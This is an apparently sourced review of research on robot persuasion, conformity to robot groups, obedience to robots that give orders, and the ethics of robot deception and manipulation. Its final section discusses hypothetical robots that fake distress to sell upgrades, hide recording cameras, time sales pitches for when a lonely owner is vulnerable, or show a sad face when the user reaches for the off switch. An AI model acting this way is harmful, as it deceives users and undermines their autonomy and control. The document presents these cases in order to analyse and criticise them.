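Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 22 people in each of two groups, as in the height experiment, a difference usually has to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is small, researchers will detect it only when chance has made it look larger. The wrist exercise offers stronger evidence. Its estimate for goodwill is also imprecise, plausibly anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.8 standard deviations, but even the low end is a moderate effect.

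That result may not carry over to choices people care about more. The participants had no injury to treat and no strong reason to stop or continue, and cues should work well in such conditions. Vonschallen and colleagues add that single features of a message generally have small effects on persuasion between people. A robot that changes its wording, gaze and gestures together may persuade people more than one that changes only its wording, but the experiments rarely compare such combinations with each part alone.

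There is less evidence on how long these effects last. In the health review by Xu and colleagues, 14 of 18 laboratory studies and 11 of 20 field studies involved a single interaction. The longest study used a training robot in cardiac rehabilitation for three to six months. Novelty may therefore explain some of the effects. The review found that designers often use praise, but it did not assess which strategies worked, because the studies differed too much in their aims and measures.

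How long a robot's influence needs to last depends on what it is persuading people to do. A robot that asks for a donation or recommends a purchase needs to influence someone only once, but one that supports rehabilitation has to keep people exercising for months, so an effect that fades after a week has little value.

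## Pressure from a group of robots

If several robots all give the same answer, a person may switch to match them even when the robots make no argument for it, because people often conform to other people in this way. Researchers have tested this effect mainly by repeating a classic psychology experiment with robots in place of people.

### Asch's line experiment

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat with a group of people who secretly worked for Asch and answered first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the whole group gave the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone almost never made a mistake, but students who sat with the group gave its wrong answer in about a third of those 12 rounds. About a quarter of the students never gave the group's wrong answer.

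Psychologists call it informational conformity when an unsure person takes the group's answer as evidence, and normative conformity when the person only wants to fit in. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, summarise variations on Asch's experiment that suggest both reasons matter. People conformed less when they wrote their answers down privately, as they would if they mainly wanted to fit in. They conformed more when the lines they were comparing were closer in length and the right answer was harder to see. A single group member who gave a different answer from the rest reduced conformity sharply.

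### The line task with robots

*A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues, 2014) compared a group of four people with a group of four Nao robots, humanoids 58 centimetres tall. Adults conformed to the people but not significantly to the robots. A second paper from the same team, *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Rácz and colleagues, 2016), describes the method in detail. The group first answered three easy rounds correctly to show it understood the task. It then chose the wrong line 30 times in a row, on 15 comparisons that people often got wrong when alone and 15 that they rarely got wrong.

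The team also used a language task, in which everyone gave the past tense of a different verb. The group always used the regular ending. Participants picked up this habit from the human group, for example by saying "weaved" instead of "wove", but not from the robots.

Vollmer and colleagues followed Asch's original experiment more closely. They assigned 60 adults to judge lines alone, with three people or with three Nao robots. The experimenter called the robots Snap, Crackle and Pop and made eye contact with them as if they were participants. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the real participant, which was meant to add some pressure.

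When the group was wrong, adults sitting with people made significantly more mistakes than adults working alone, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. Adults sitting with robots did about as well as those working alone. Each condition had 20 participants, so a small effect of the robots could have gone undetected, but the results rule out one as large as the human group's.

The researchers then repeated the task with 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area. Twenty-one worked alone and 22 sat with the robots. The children with robots made significantly more mistakes when the robots were wrong, but not when the robots were right, so the robots' novelty had not simply distracted them.

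When the robots were wrong, 74% of these children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Each round had two wrong lines, so a child who misjudged the lengths might pick the robots' line about half the time. If so, about 26% of the wrong answers would have matched by chance, equal to the 26% that didn't match, and the robots' influence would explain the rest, roughly half.

It is less clear why the children conformed. They may have wanted to fit in, but they may also have thought the robots knew better. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*, Alan Wagner, who worked on the simulated evacuations described earlier, relates the result to "automation bias", the faith people often place in machines. Vollmer and colleagues also consider that the children may have been responding to the authority of the adult who brought the robots. They argue that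 this would still be a form of peer pressure, because a robot usually has an owner who can exert influence through it.

### A game without an obvious answer

In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) suspected that adults had resisted robots because the robots' answers were plainly false, so they replaced the line task with a card game. Thirty adults each played 20 rounds with three MyKeepon robots, snowman-shaped toys 15 centimetres tall. In each round, the player heard a word such as "irony" and chose which of six whimsical drawings best represented it. The player could then change the choice before learning the official answer.

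Only half the players saw how many of the group had chosen each card before making their final choice. In six of the rounds, the software made all three robots agree on a plausible card that the player had not chosen. Players who saw the counts switched to the robots' card 29% of the time (about 26 of 90 opportunities), compared with 6% (about 5 of 90) for those who did not.

Most of these players seem to have taken the robots' choices as information. When Salomons and colleagues asked whether they had changed answers because of the robots and why, 69% said that the robots seemed intelligent or that a majority is usually right. None mentioned peer pressure. For the word "control", every player chose the drawing of a hand holding a tornado and kept that answer. But players who switched more often also reported feeling more pressure (*r* = 0.63), so the wish to fit in may have influenced them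 too. One player felt manipulated and changed answers to go against the robots, which looks like reactance.

Players also became less willing to follow the robots after being misled. They switched again at the next opportunity 55% of the time when their switch had turned out to be right, compared with 29% when it had turned out to be wrong. Salomons and colleagues interpret this as a loss of trust. However, the percentages come from at most 26 switches, and the fifth of the six rounds was a "control" round with a clear answer, so some players may have stopped switching there only for that reason.

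### Why the task matters

The same robots might influence people in the card game but not in the line task because people start out less certain in the card game. Suppose a player thinks the first of two cards is 60% likely to be right, and three robots then choose the second. If the player believes that each robot is right 60% of the time and judges independently, the second card is now about 69% likely to be right, and switching makes sense. A player who started out 99% sure of the first card should still give the second only about a 3% chance. Adults comparing clearly different lines are similarly sure, so the robots' answers give them almost no reason to switch. Only a wish to fit in could lead them to switch, and adults seem to feel little such wish with small robots.

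The calculation also depends on the robots judging independently. Three robots that run the same software will probably make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is no stronger evidence than one robot's answer. In the example, the second card's probability would rise only to 50%. People may not allow for this. In *The black sheep effect* (2019), participants who received advice from two robots could treat each robot's opinion as a separate vote. A deployer could make weak advice look well supported by having more robots repeat it.

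The difference in tasks does not explain everything, as a comparison of the experiments shows.

| Experiment | Robots | Task | Conformity to robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandstetter and colleagues | 4 | Clear and unclear lines, past tenses | Not significant in adults |
| Vollmer and colleagues | 3 | Clear lines | None found in adults, significant in children |
| Salomons and colleagues | 3 | Choosing a drawing for a word | Significant in adults |
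| Shiomi and Hagita | 2, 4 or 6 | Lines 1 to 3 mm different | Adults conformed more to 6 than to 2 or 4 |

Brandstetter and colleagues included lines that were hard to judge, and adults still did not follow the robots. Uncertainty gives people a reason to look for help, but they also have to believe the robots can help. Robots that choose the wrong line 30 times in a row may lose credibility even on hard comparisons, and people may not see a robot as an authority on English verbs. In the card game, by contrast, the robots' first choice was right in three of the six test rounds.

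The number of robots may matter too. In Shiomi and Hagita's (2019) *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, 54 adults judged very similar lines after hearing wrong answers from two, four or six tabletop robots. People conformed significantly more to six robots than to two or four, though they did not report feeling more influenced by six. Conformity to human groups, by contrast, rises little beyond three or four people. No participants worked alone, so it is unclear how many of the matching answers were ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes should be about equally common in all three groups, though, and so do not explain the difference between them.

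### Whether adults want to fit in with robots

Later work suggests that adults are somewhat susceptible to normative pressure from robots. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues ran another subjective game with 63 people and concluded that robots cause both kinds of conformity. In *Excluded by Robots*, people played a ball-tossing game with two robots that did not look human. Those who received only 10% of the throws felt rejected and ignored. That experiment did not measure conformity, but people who mind being left out by robots may also want to be accepted by them.

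Adults may also feel more pressure when other people are present. In *Adults still can't resist*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) object that Vollmer and colleagues tested people only when they were alone among robots, whereas a robot is more likely to be outnumbered by people. They found that a single robot in a group of people could produce normative conformity in adults. Disagreeing with a robot may be more awkward in front of colleagues.

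### Several persuaders and a persuaded companion

When robots openly try to persuade people, a group is not always more influential than a single robot. *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024), a Western Sydney University study with 73 participants, found that people were more receptive to a single robot than to a group. The group was small, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding that six robots produce more conformity than two. An earlier paper by the same team, *Effect of number of robots on perceived persuasion and competence*, also used few robots, with one or two talking to people who were choosing between two drinks.

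The 2024 study also found the small Nao more persuasive than the taller Pepper, but *Two vs one robot*, a thesis on the same research, reports that size had no effect. The thesis divided people into eight groups by robot size, number of robots and gender. With 73 people, that would leave only about nine in each group, so neither result on size is secure.

People may feel outnumbered when two robots push the same choice. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, cite an experiment in which adding more persuaders on the same side made people feel more alienated and persuaded fewer of them. They also cite work in which people changed their preferences more after watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent than after the robot tried to persuade them directly.

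Sasaki and Inaba tested this kind of observed persuasion with 480 people in a text chat, without robots. An agent running on GPT-4.1 argued for healthier eating. In three of the four groups, a second agent, Yuu, took part as a fellow listener. Yuu was sceptical at first and either accepted the advice in the third of five turns or never accepted it. In some groups, Yuu and the participant had a friendly chat beforehand.

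Before the chat, people rated how they ate on a five-point scale, and afterwards they rated how they would like to eat. The researchers measured attitude change as the difference between the two ratings. The table shows how each group differed from the people who talked to the persuader alone, as reported by Sasaki and Inaba.

| Second agent | Attitude change compared with no second agent |
|---|---|
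| Accepted the advice, after a friendly chat | +0.27 |
| Accepted the advice, no earlier chat | −0.16 |
| Never accepted it, after a friendly chat | −0.36 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. A companion that stayed sceptical made the persuader less effective, but there is no firm evidence that a companion that gave in made the persuader more effective than it was alone. Participants' acceptance jumped in the turn when Yuu agreed, but partly because Yuu's scepticism had held it down in the first two turns. Participants rated their acceptance after the conversation, and they had practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument beforehand. This may have led them to notice Yuu's change of mind and report a similar one of their own.

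### Children in classrooms, play and therapy

The result with children matters because designers already build social robots for schools, early childcare and therapy. Children in these settings often face questions they can't yet answer, so they have more reason to rely on a robot than the children who compared lines in the experiment. Vollmer and colleagues warn that conforming to robots can cause problems even when nobody intends harm, since a robot may repeat a bias in its training data or misinterpret what it has observed. They also ask whether a robot's product recommendations would work better than ordinary advertising. Conformity can also help, for example if robots that take part in an exercise encourage a child to join in. The researchers call for a discussion of rules to protect children, which a later section covers.

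The harm a wrong answer does depends on why the child repeats it. A pupil who says that 6 × 7 is 48 only to agree with the robots still knows the right answer, but one who believes them has learned a mistake. In therapy, even agreeing just to fit in can be harmful. If a child goes along with a robot's suggestion that they felt angry, the therapist may act on a feeling the child never had. Researchers could separate the two reasons by letting some children answer privately, since those who conform only to fit in should then mostly give their own answers.

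The experiment tested only children aged seven to nine and adults 18 or older, so it doesn't show at what age children begin to resist. Vollmer and colleagues doubted that younger children would understand the task. They also had no group of children answering alongside other children, because young children are rarely convincing accomplices. The robots may therefore have influenced the children much less than classmates would, or about as much. The experiment used three robots, but a family is more likely to own just one, which may not exert the same pressure.

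The researchers also did not test the children again after the session. At the end, they told the children that the robots had been trying to trick them, so the children had no chance to discover the errors themselves and adjust, as some of the adult card players seem to have done. In a follow-up study, robots that are sometimes wrong could teach children unfamiliar facts, and researchers could question the children alone a week later. A teacher or one of the robots could also openly disagree with the other robots, since a single dissenter greatly weakens conformity in human groups.

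## Obedience to robots that give orders

Some robots give orders as part of an assigned role, such as running an experiment, guarding a door or supervising work. People may obey because of that role, even if they find the order pointless and think little of the robot. Most experiments on such obedience adapt a study that the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963.

### Milgram's experiment and its softer versions

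Milgram told 40 men at Yale University that they were helping with research on learning. Each man acted as a "teacher" and had to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks rose one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with a fixed series of increasingly firm prods. According to the British Psychological Society, 26 of the 40 continued to the highest level, two steps beyond a switch marked as a dangerous, severe shock.

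Many of the men became extremely distressed, and Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues note in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* that ethical considerations now prevent a full replication. Researchers can still run a shortened version, but according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the apparent shocks must stop at 150 volts, the tenth button, and the researchers must look after participants' mental state afterwards. In Milgram's data, most people who went past 150 volts continued to the end, so the shortened version gives a rough idea of who might have done so. Other researchers have replaced the shocks with a boring task.

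### Renaming files for a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues gave participants the boring task of changing file name endings by hand from .jpg to .png. The files came in batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants did not know how many batches there would be. The researchers said they needed the data for machine learning. They told every participant three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough.

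Half the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The others worked under a small Nao robot with a childlike voice. The researchers introduced the robot as highly advanced, but a hidden operator controlled it. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* explains that the robot's chest light blinked as if the robot were thinking, which gave the operator time to choose a reply.

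Two of the researchers describe the prods in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). When someone tried to quit, the experimenter first said "Please continue. We need more data." If the person still wanted to quit, the experimenter said that there was not enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. Anyone who still refused could stop. If someone gave in and later tried to quit again, the experimenter restarted from the first prod. Even weak prods can keep people working when used in a series. A person with an 85% chance of resisting any one prod has only a 52% chance of resisting all four (0.85⁴).

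When the man gave the orders, 86% of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% when the robot did. These percentages fit 12 of 14 people with the man and 6 of 13 with the robot. With a group that small, the true rate for the robot could plausibly be from about 20% to 75%.

Many participants argued with the robot, suggested compromises or reminded it that they were free to leave. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that they complained more crudely to the robot than others did to the man, sometimes swearing at it. Afterwards, some said the robot might have been broken, although they had kept working for it. About 76% considered the robot a legitimate authority but struggled to say why. Since only 46% obeyed to the end, at least 30% must have accepted its authority and still stopped early.

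Some participants seemed to care more about the people behind the robot than about the robot itself. When it said it was telling the lead researcher that the experiment was over, several looked nervous or guilty, and one begged it not to tell him. Some had realised that a person was controlling it. Cormier and colleagues suggest that participants may attribute the robot's authority to a person.

In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) compared these results with those for two machines that look nothing like a person.

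| Who gave the orders | Stayed for 80 minutes |
|---|---|
| Man in a lab coat | 86% |
| Nao humanoid | 46% |
| Disc-shaped Roomba | 38% |
| Computer server with lights and sounds | 50% |

They found no effect on obedience from the robot's body or from whether participants thought it acted by itself or under remote control. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. But the groups were too small to rule out even large differences between the machines.

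The gap between robot and human was smaller in a later version of the experiment. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a person. The study used the larger Pepper robot and tested people in Poland instead of Canada, so it isn't clear why the gap shrank.

### Giving electric shocks on a robot's orders

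In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a robot in charge of the shortened shock experiment. They screened out people who might know Milgram's work, then assigned 20 participants to a robot and 20 to a professor. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

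The experiment is good evidence that most people in this setting will go at least this far for a robot. Since 18 of 20 obeyed, the true share is probably above two thirds. It is much weaker evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor. The difference would have been statistically significant only if 11 or fewer of the 20 had obeyed the robot. The experiment would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in the Canadian file-renaming experiment, but it would usually have missed one as large as the gap in the 2025 version.

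The result also shows a ceiling effect, because nearly everyone obeyed the professor, leaving little room for a difference to appear. The researchers could have expected this, since Doliński and colleagues had already found 90% obedience to a human experimenter. If the shocks had gone up to 450 volts, people might have stopped obeying the robot sooner than the professor, or they might have obeyed both equally. The experiment also had no group that chose its own shocks, so it can't show how many people would have pressed the buttons without orders.

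Putting the learner in the same room as the participant might lower obedience enough to avoid a ceiling effect and reveal any difference between a robot and a professor, without stronger shocks. In a 2024 experiment with a human authority, Doliński tested 40 people in each of four conditions and found that obedience was lower when the learner was physically present and higher when the experimenter was physically present. The same design could also test whether a robot loses authority when it gives orders over a video link, as a person seems to.

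### Robot coaches and human-likeness

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, studied delegated authority, which a superior lends to a subordinate. An experimenter introduced participants to a coach and left the room. The participants then practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, supposedly to prepare for a test. Whenever they asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising, more firmly each time. The fifth request ended the session. The robot coaches ran without a hidden operator.

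The researchers tested 60 civilians and then 91 US Air Force Academy cadets. The table gives the average time people practised between their first and fifth requests to stop.

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid about 1.8 metres tall | not tested | 7.8 minutes |

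People continued much longer for a human than for any robot. The differences between robots were not significant, and neither a human-like shape nor a large body increased their authority. However, all the robots used the same synthetic voice, so a robot that also sounded and behaved like a person might have more authority. In the civilian experiment, half the participants saw their coach only on live video. They practised for 11.7 minutes on average, compared with 15.6 for those whose coach was in the room, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.054).

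Participants practised for ten or so minutes under a robot, but not all of that time was due to the robot. They received made-up scores only just above the pass mark, which gave them a good reason to practise more, and no group practised without a coach for comparison. Several participants also complained that the coach's feedback did not help them learn, so they had reason to doubt its judgement about when they were ready.

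Haring and colleagues thought that cadets, who live under a chain of command, might obey robots more than civilians do, but the cadets did not. The cadets' human coach was a fourth-year cadet, while most participants were in their first year, so her rank, which none of the robots had, may have made participants more willing to obey her. The researchers could have tested this by giving a robot an official place in the chain of command.

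### Robots that punish and guard

People may be less likely to obey a robot when they lose something by obeying. In *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, Jois and Wagner (2021) had 40 people sort coloured chips while wearing an exoskeleton, a wooden frame with motors that could lock their arms. Participants earned a $3 bonus if they sorted 40 chips in two minutes. If they made a mistake or worked too slowly, a recorded voice told them they were being punished and had to stop, then let them continue after ten seconds. In one of the two rounds, the exoskeleton also locked their arms, though they could still try to work around it.

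For half the participants, the robot gave the punishments by itself. For the others, the experimenter pressed a button to lock the exoskeleton, and the recording was in the experimenter's voice. People complied with every punishment in 30 of 40 rounds with the human and in 21 of 40 with the robot. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the test treated the rounds as independent even though each person played two, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

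The bonus gave people a reason to disobey. They had three seconds per chip, so each ten-second stop meant sorting about three fewer chips. Some said afterwards that they had kept going for the money, and a few had taken the spoken punishment as only a warning. People punished by the robot made about two more mistakes per round. The robot may have distracted them, or those who ignored it may have made mistakes because they were sorting with locked arms.

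In a field experiment that Jois and Wagner cite, Agrawal and Williams placed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, at the exit of a public building on two Sundays. The robot told people to use another door 30 metres away. These people had not signed up for a study. The researchers chose this design partly so that any authority would come from the robot and not from themselves.

At first, the robot spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. In the main experiment, it had no sign, but it spread its arms and raised its body if someone kept approaching. People rated this version as more aggressive, and 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed. The drop could be due to chance, and the missing sign may have mattered as much as the arms, but there is no indication that looking threatening helped.

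Agrawal and Williams suggest that people obeyed more out of trust than because of the robot's authority. They base this partly on the finding that those who obeyed seemed to feel safer. This evidence is poor because the difference was not quite significant and the questionnaire's safety scale labelled 5 "extremely unsafe", so some people who chose a high number may have been frightened. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, cites the same experiment as showing that people obey a guard more when it seems human-like, but the ratings were nearly equal (2.74 and 2.55 out of 5) and did not differ significantly.

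Firmness can still help in some situations. Jois and Wagner describe another study in which a humanoid robot approached pedestrians who were looking at their phones and asked them to stop. More people complied when it approached like a security guard telling someone off than when its approach was friendly. These pedestrians were breaking a familiar rule, whereas the people leaving the building had done nothing wrong.

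### A robot that is more persuasive without authority

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that putting a robot in charge can make it less persuasive. Thirty-two people did difficult attention and memory tasks. They gave an answer, heard the robot, Pepper, give a different one, and then gave a final answer. Saunderson ran the experiment for half of them and presented Pepper as a helper, while Pepper ran it for the others and was alone in the room with them.

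Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the robot Pepper persuaded around 60% of both men and women when it acted as a helper. When it was in charge, it persuaded around 25% of men and 45% of women. If the groups were balanced, the 25% and 45% figures each come from about eight people, so the difference between men and women is uncertain.

The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes tests of formal authority, which comes from a role such as being someone's teacher, and real authority, which comes from control over decisions such as who gets money. Everyone did the tasks first with the robot Pepper paying for correct answers, then with Pepper taking money away for wrong ones. Pepper was more persuasive when it offered rewards.

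Saunderson and Nejat relate this to prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept more risk to avoid a loss. If participants saw Pepper's answer as safer than their own, the theory predicts that they would prefer it more when they could win money. But the rewards always came first, so by the second half people may have become less interested in Pepper's advice or more confident in their own answers.

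The researchers offer three possible reasons why Pepper did worse in charge:

- People may not have accepted it as a legitimate authority. Saunderson argues that this takes a shared identity and enough trust to believe in a common goal, and most participants had no history with a social robot.
- They may have found its behaviour dominant. In Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*, participants call the authoritative Pepper "inhuman" and "creepy".
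- They may have felt that it threatened their autonomy, which would produce reactance.

Pepper may also have been more persuasive as a helper partly because a human experimenter lent it authority. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* includes a recording in which the experimenter hears a participant's answer and then asks Pepper what it thinks. This suggests to the participant that Pepper's opinion is worth having. When Pepper was in charge, nobody was there to vouch for it. The researchers could have tested this explanation by having a person introduce Pepper as the one in charge and recommend its advice before leaving the room.

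Cosmos reports that Pepper's suggestions were always correct in both conditions, so participants who resisted the authoritative robot were rejecting correct answers.

### Why the results differ

Authority can also increase a robot's influence. In one experiment McClurg describes, people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. In another, people worked with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced them more.

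The first difference between the experiments is whether the robot gave orders or advice. Whoever runs an experiment can reasonably decide when it has enough data, so a participant who accepts the robot's role has a reason to keep renaming files. But running a memory test doesn't improve Pepper's memory, so the same role gives participants no reason to accept its answer. A robot's authority may even make its advice less welcome if the advice sounds like an order. The radar coaches fall in between, because they told participants to continue but based this on a judgement of the participants' performance, which participants could doubt.

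Refusing was also harder in some studies than in others. Participants who were renaming files had to refuse four times in a row, face to face, before they could stop, while those advised by Pepper only had to repeat their first answer to reject its advice. Leaving by the other door took less effort than arguing with a large robot, and obeying the exoskeleton could cost people their bonus. Refusing a person is also more awkward than refusing a machine, which may help explain why people usually obeyed humans more.

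A third possibility is that people obey the laboratory and treat the robot as its messenger, a version of the earlier argument that people's response to a robot depends on who deploys it. One participant begged the robot not to tell the lead researcher, and the server kept about as many people working as the humanoid did, which both fit this explanation. But people obeyed the man in the lab coat more than Nao, which should not have happened if only the laboratory mattered. A robot seems to have some of an institution's authority, though usually less than a person does.

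The difference between orders and advice best explains why authority helped in some experiments and hurt in Saunderson and Nejat's. How hard it was to refuse better explains why results differed among the experiments with orders. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Researchers could have the same robot, in the same role, order some people to repeat a memory task and advise others on the answer. In each group, some people could refuse by pressing a button, while the rest would have to refuse aloud.

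None of these explanations requires much trust in the robot's ability, which fits the earlier point that obedience needs less trust than persuasion does.

### A robot supervisor at work

The explanations lead to different predictions about a robot that supervises employees.

| Explanation | Prediction for a robot supervisor |
|---|---|
| People accept its right to give orders | Workers follow its instructions about shifts and deadlines more readily than its advice on how to do the job |
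| Refusing is costly | Workers obey more if refusals go on their record, and less if they can decline with a button |
| People obey the institution | Obedience depends mainly on how workers see their employer, and a screen with the same messages does about as well |
| Orders threaten people's autonomy | Workers resist commands and penalties more than a colleague's reminders and bonuses |

Jois and Wagner cite an experiment that supports the first prediction. People assembled parts in a team with a robot and often chose to let it decide who did what. The more of these decisions the robot made, the more interested they were in working with it again. People may accept a robot dividing up the work if it makes the team more efficient.

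People can obey a robot and still get less done than they would for a person. In the 2025 file-renaming experiment, according to SWPS University, participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the person, or 37% fewer under the robot. The university also reports an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the person. But 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours, so a few people who had almost stopped working probably raised that average, which makes the number of files the safer measure.

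Results differed in the radar task, where people practised for less time under a robot than under a human coach, but were about as accurate while practising and did not rush through the images. They expected a test, so they had their own reason to do well, while people renaming files had almost none. A robot supervisor may therefore work better where employees already care about the result than where it has to motivate them.

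Laboratory obedience rates probably do not carry over directly to a workplace. Participants could leave without losing anything, but an employee who defies a robot supervisor may lose pay or a job, which should increase obedience even if the robot has little authority of its own. Employees also have months to learn which orders the company enforces. If managers never follow up when someone ignores the robot, employees may soon treat its orders as suggestions.

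## When shaping trust becomes deception or manipulation

Some of the techniques described so far work by misleading people. Pepper claimed to share people's exercise preferences before asking them to turn their wrists. In the hospital simulation, a denial preserved high trust better than the other messages. The table-clearing robot dropped bottles on purpose to help its partner. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about which of these are wrong, partly because they define deception differently.

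### Deception, manipulation and nudging

Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, calls a robot's signal deceptive if it breaks the expectations people normally attach to such a signal, usually by being false or misleading, and also serves some further purpose. The signal may be a sentence, a gesture or part of the robot's appearance. The purpose may belong to the robot's designer, maker or deployer, or to the robot itself, though only in the sense that any program has a goal.

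Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes manipulation as influence that undermines a person's autonomous, rational choice. A robot can manipulate someone without saying anything false. Suppose a companion robot waits until its owner is lonely and upset, then truthfully mentions that its subscription is about to end. The robot manipulates the owner by timing the reminder for when the owner is least able to think about the price.

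A nudge changes behaviour subtly, without laws and without blocking any option or making it much harder to choose. Borenstein and Arkin (2016), in *Robotic Nudges*, take the term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose examples include cash machines that return the card before the money so that customers don't forget the card. This nudge works just as well on customers who know its purpose.

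| Kind of influence | How it works | What critics say it wrongs |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | It gives people a false belief or hides a relevant fact | Their beliefs |
| Manipulation | It gets round their judgement, for example by exploiting guilt | Their autonomy |
| Nudging | It changes how options appear but leaves them open | Their autonomy if it is hidden, and their interests if it serves someone else |

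A robot can deceive, manipulate and harm someone at once. If it fakes distress to sell an upgrade, it deceives its owner about its condition and manipulates the owner's sympathy, and the owner may also lose money. But these wrongs don't always occur together, since a person may benefit from a lie or be harmed by an honest sales pitch.

### Hidden abilities and betrayal

Danaher divides robot deception into three types, according to what the robot misleads people about. In external state deception, the robot misleads people about the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. In superficial state deception, it appears to have an ability or feeling that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away from someone undressing while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording.

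Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind because it can amount to betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something from a stranger, and thick ones, such as friendship. Thick relations rest on shared history and a sense of belonging, and carry duties of loyalty. Companies market some robots as companions and design them to build this kind of bond. If such a robot secretly works against its user, the maker has betrayed someone it encouraged to expect loyalty. A benefit to society therefore can't excuse this deception as easily as it might excuse deception by a robot that only serves coffee.

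The argument assumes that a person and a robot can have a real bond. Danaher defends this with ethical behaviourism. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so people judge whether a friend cares about them by how the friend behaves. On this view, biology and brains don't give better evidence, so a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares deserves the same treatment. A robot's smile is then deceptive if the rest of its behaviour contradicts it, not merely because it comes from a robot. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but following people round the room and describing their clothes would.

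The argument's weak point is that people often know why a robot behaves as it does. If a designer wrote a rule that produces a sad face whenever the user reaches for the off switch, the rule fully explains the face, so there is no need to suppose that the robot is sad. Nobody has comparable evidence about a friend. Danaher's requirement of consistency partly answers this, because a robot that looked sad only when this kept the user engaged would fail it. But a better program could make the robot look sad consistently for the same commercial reason.

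Danaher acknowledges the irony that hidden state deception is a special betrayal only if the robot's friendliness is not already fake. But we can condemn the hidden camera without deciding whether the friendliness is fake. Lawyers and trustees owe their clients loyalty without being their friends, and the law could place similar duties on whoever controls a robot. Danaher objects that such duties now cover few relationships, but that is a reason to extend them.

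It helps to ask whose purposes a robot's signals serve. Danaher names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, the character who writes love letters for another man to send. Similarly, a user who judges a robot only by how it acts may overlook the company that decided what it says.

### Deception that nobody intended

Some philosophers say that deception requires intent. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argue that Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts people with dementia, deceives nobody, because it works without anyone trying to convince patients that it is real. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) disagree and focus on the person who ends up with a false belief, whatever the maker intended. The harmless viceroy butterfly deceives birds by resembling the inedible monarch, although no butterfly intends it. Some people with dementia come to believe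 that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their bed for it, although the manufacturer made it as a toy for children.

This definition may be too broad. If every false belief counts, a robot vacuum cleaner deceives any owner who thinks it is fond of them, and calling a robot deceptive no longer implies that anyone did wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this. They judge whether a deception is wrong by its likely effects on individuals and society, and they hold designers and sellers partly responsible for harm they should have foreseen, even if they never meant people to form the false belief. The robot bears no responsibility, since people programmed or trained it.

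Sharkey and Sharkey describe two kinds of harm. People who think a robot cares about them may neglect human relationships, tell it secrets that a company can read, or buy what it recommends. People who overestimate its understanding may give it jobs it can't do. For instance, a robot minding a child may not be able to tell whether the child is using scissors for a craft project or is about to put them in a toaster.

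The evidence for the second kind is stronger, since earlier experiments showed people following robots that made obvious mistakes. For the first, Sharkey and Sharkey rely on indirect evidence, such as studies of children in Romanian orphanages and of infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers, because it would be unethical to leave babies with robots as an experiment. Those studies show the damage done by a lack of care, but not that a child with attentive parents would suffer from believing that a robot is a friend. Sharkey and Sharkey call the risks to children speculative.

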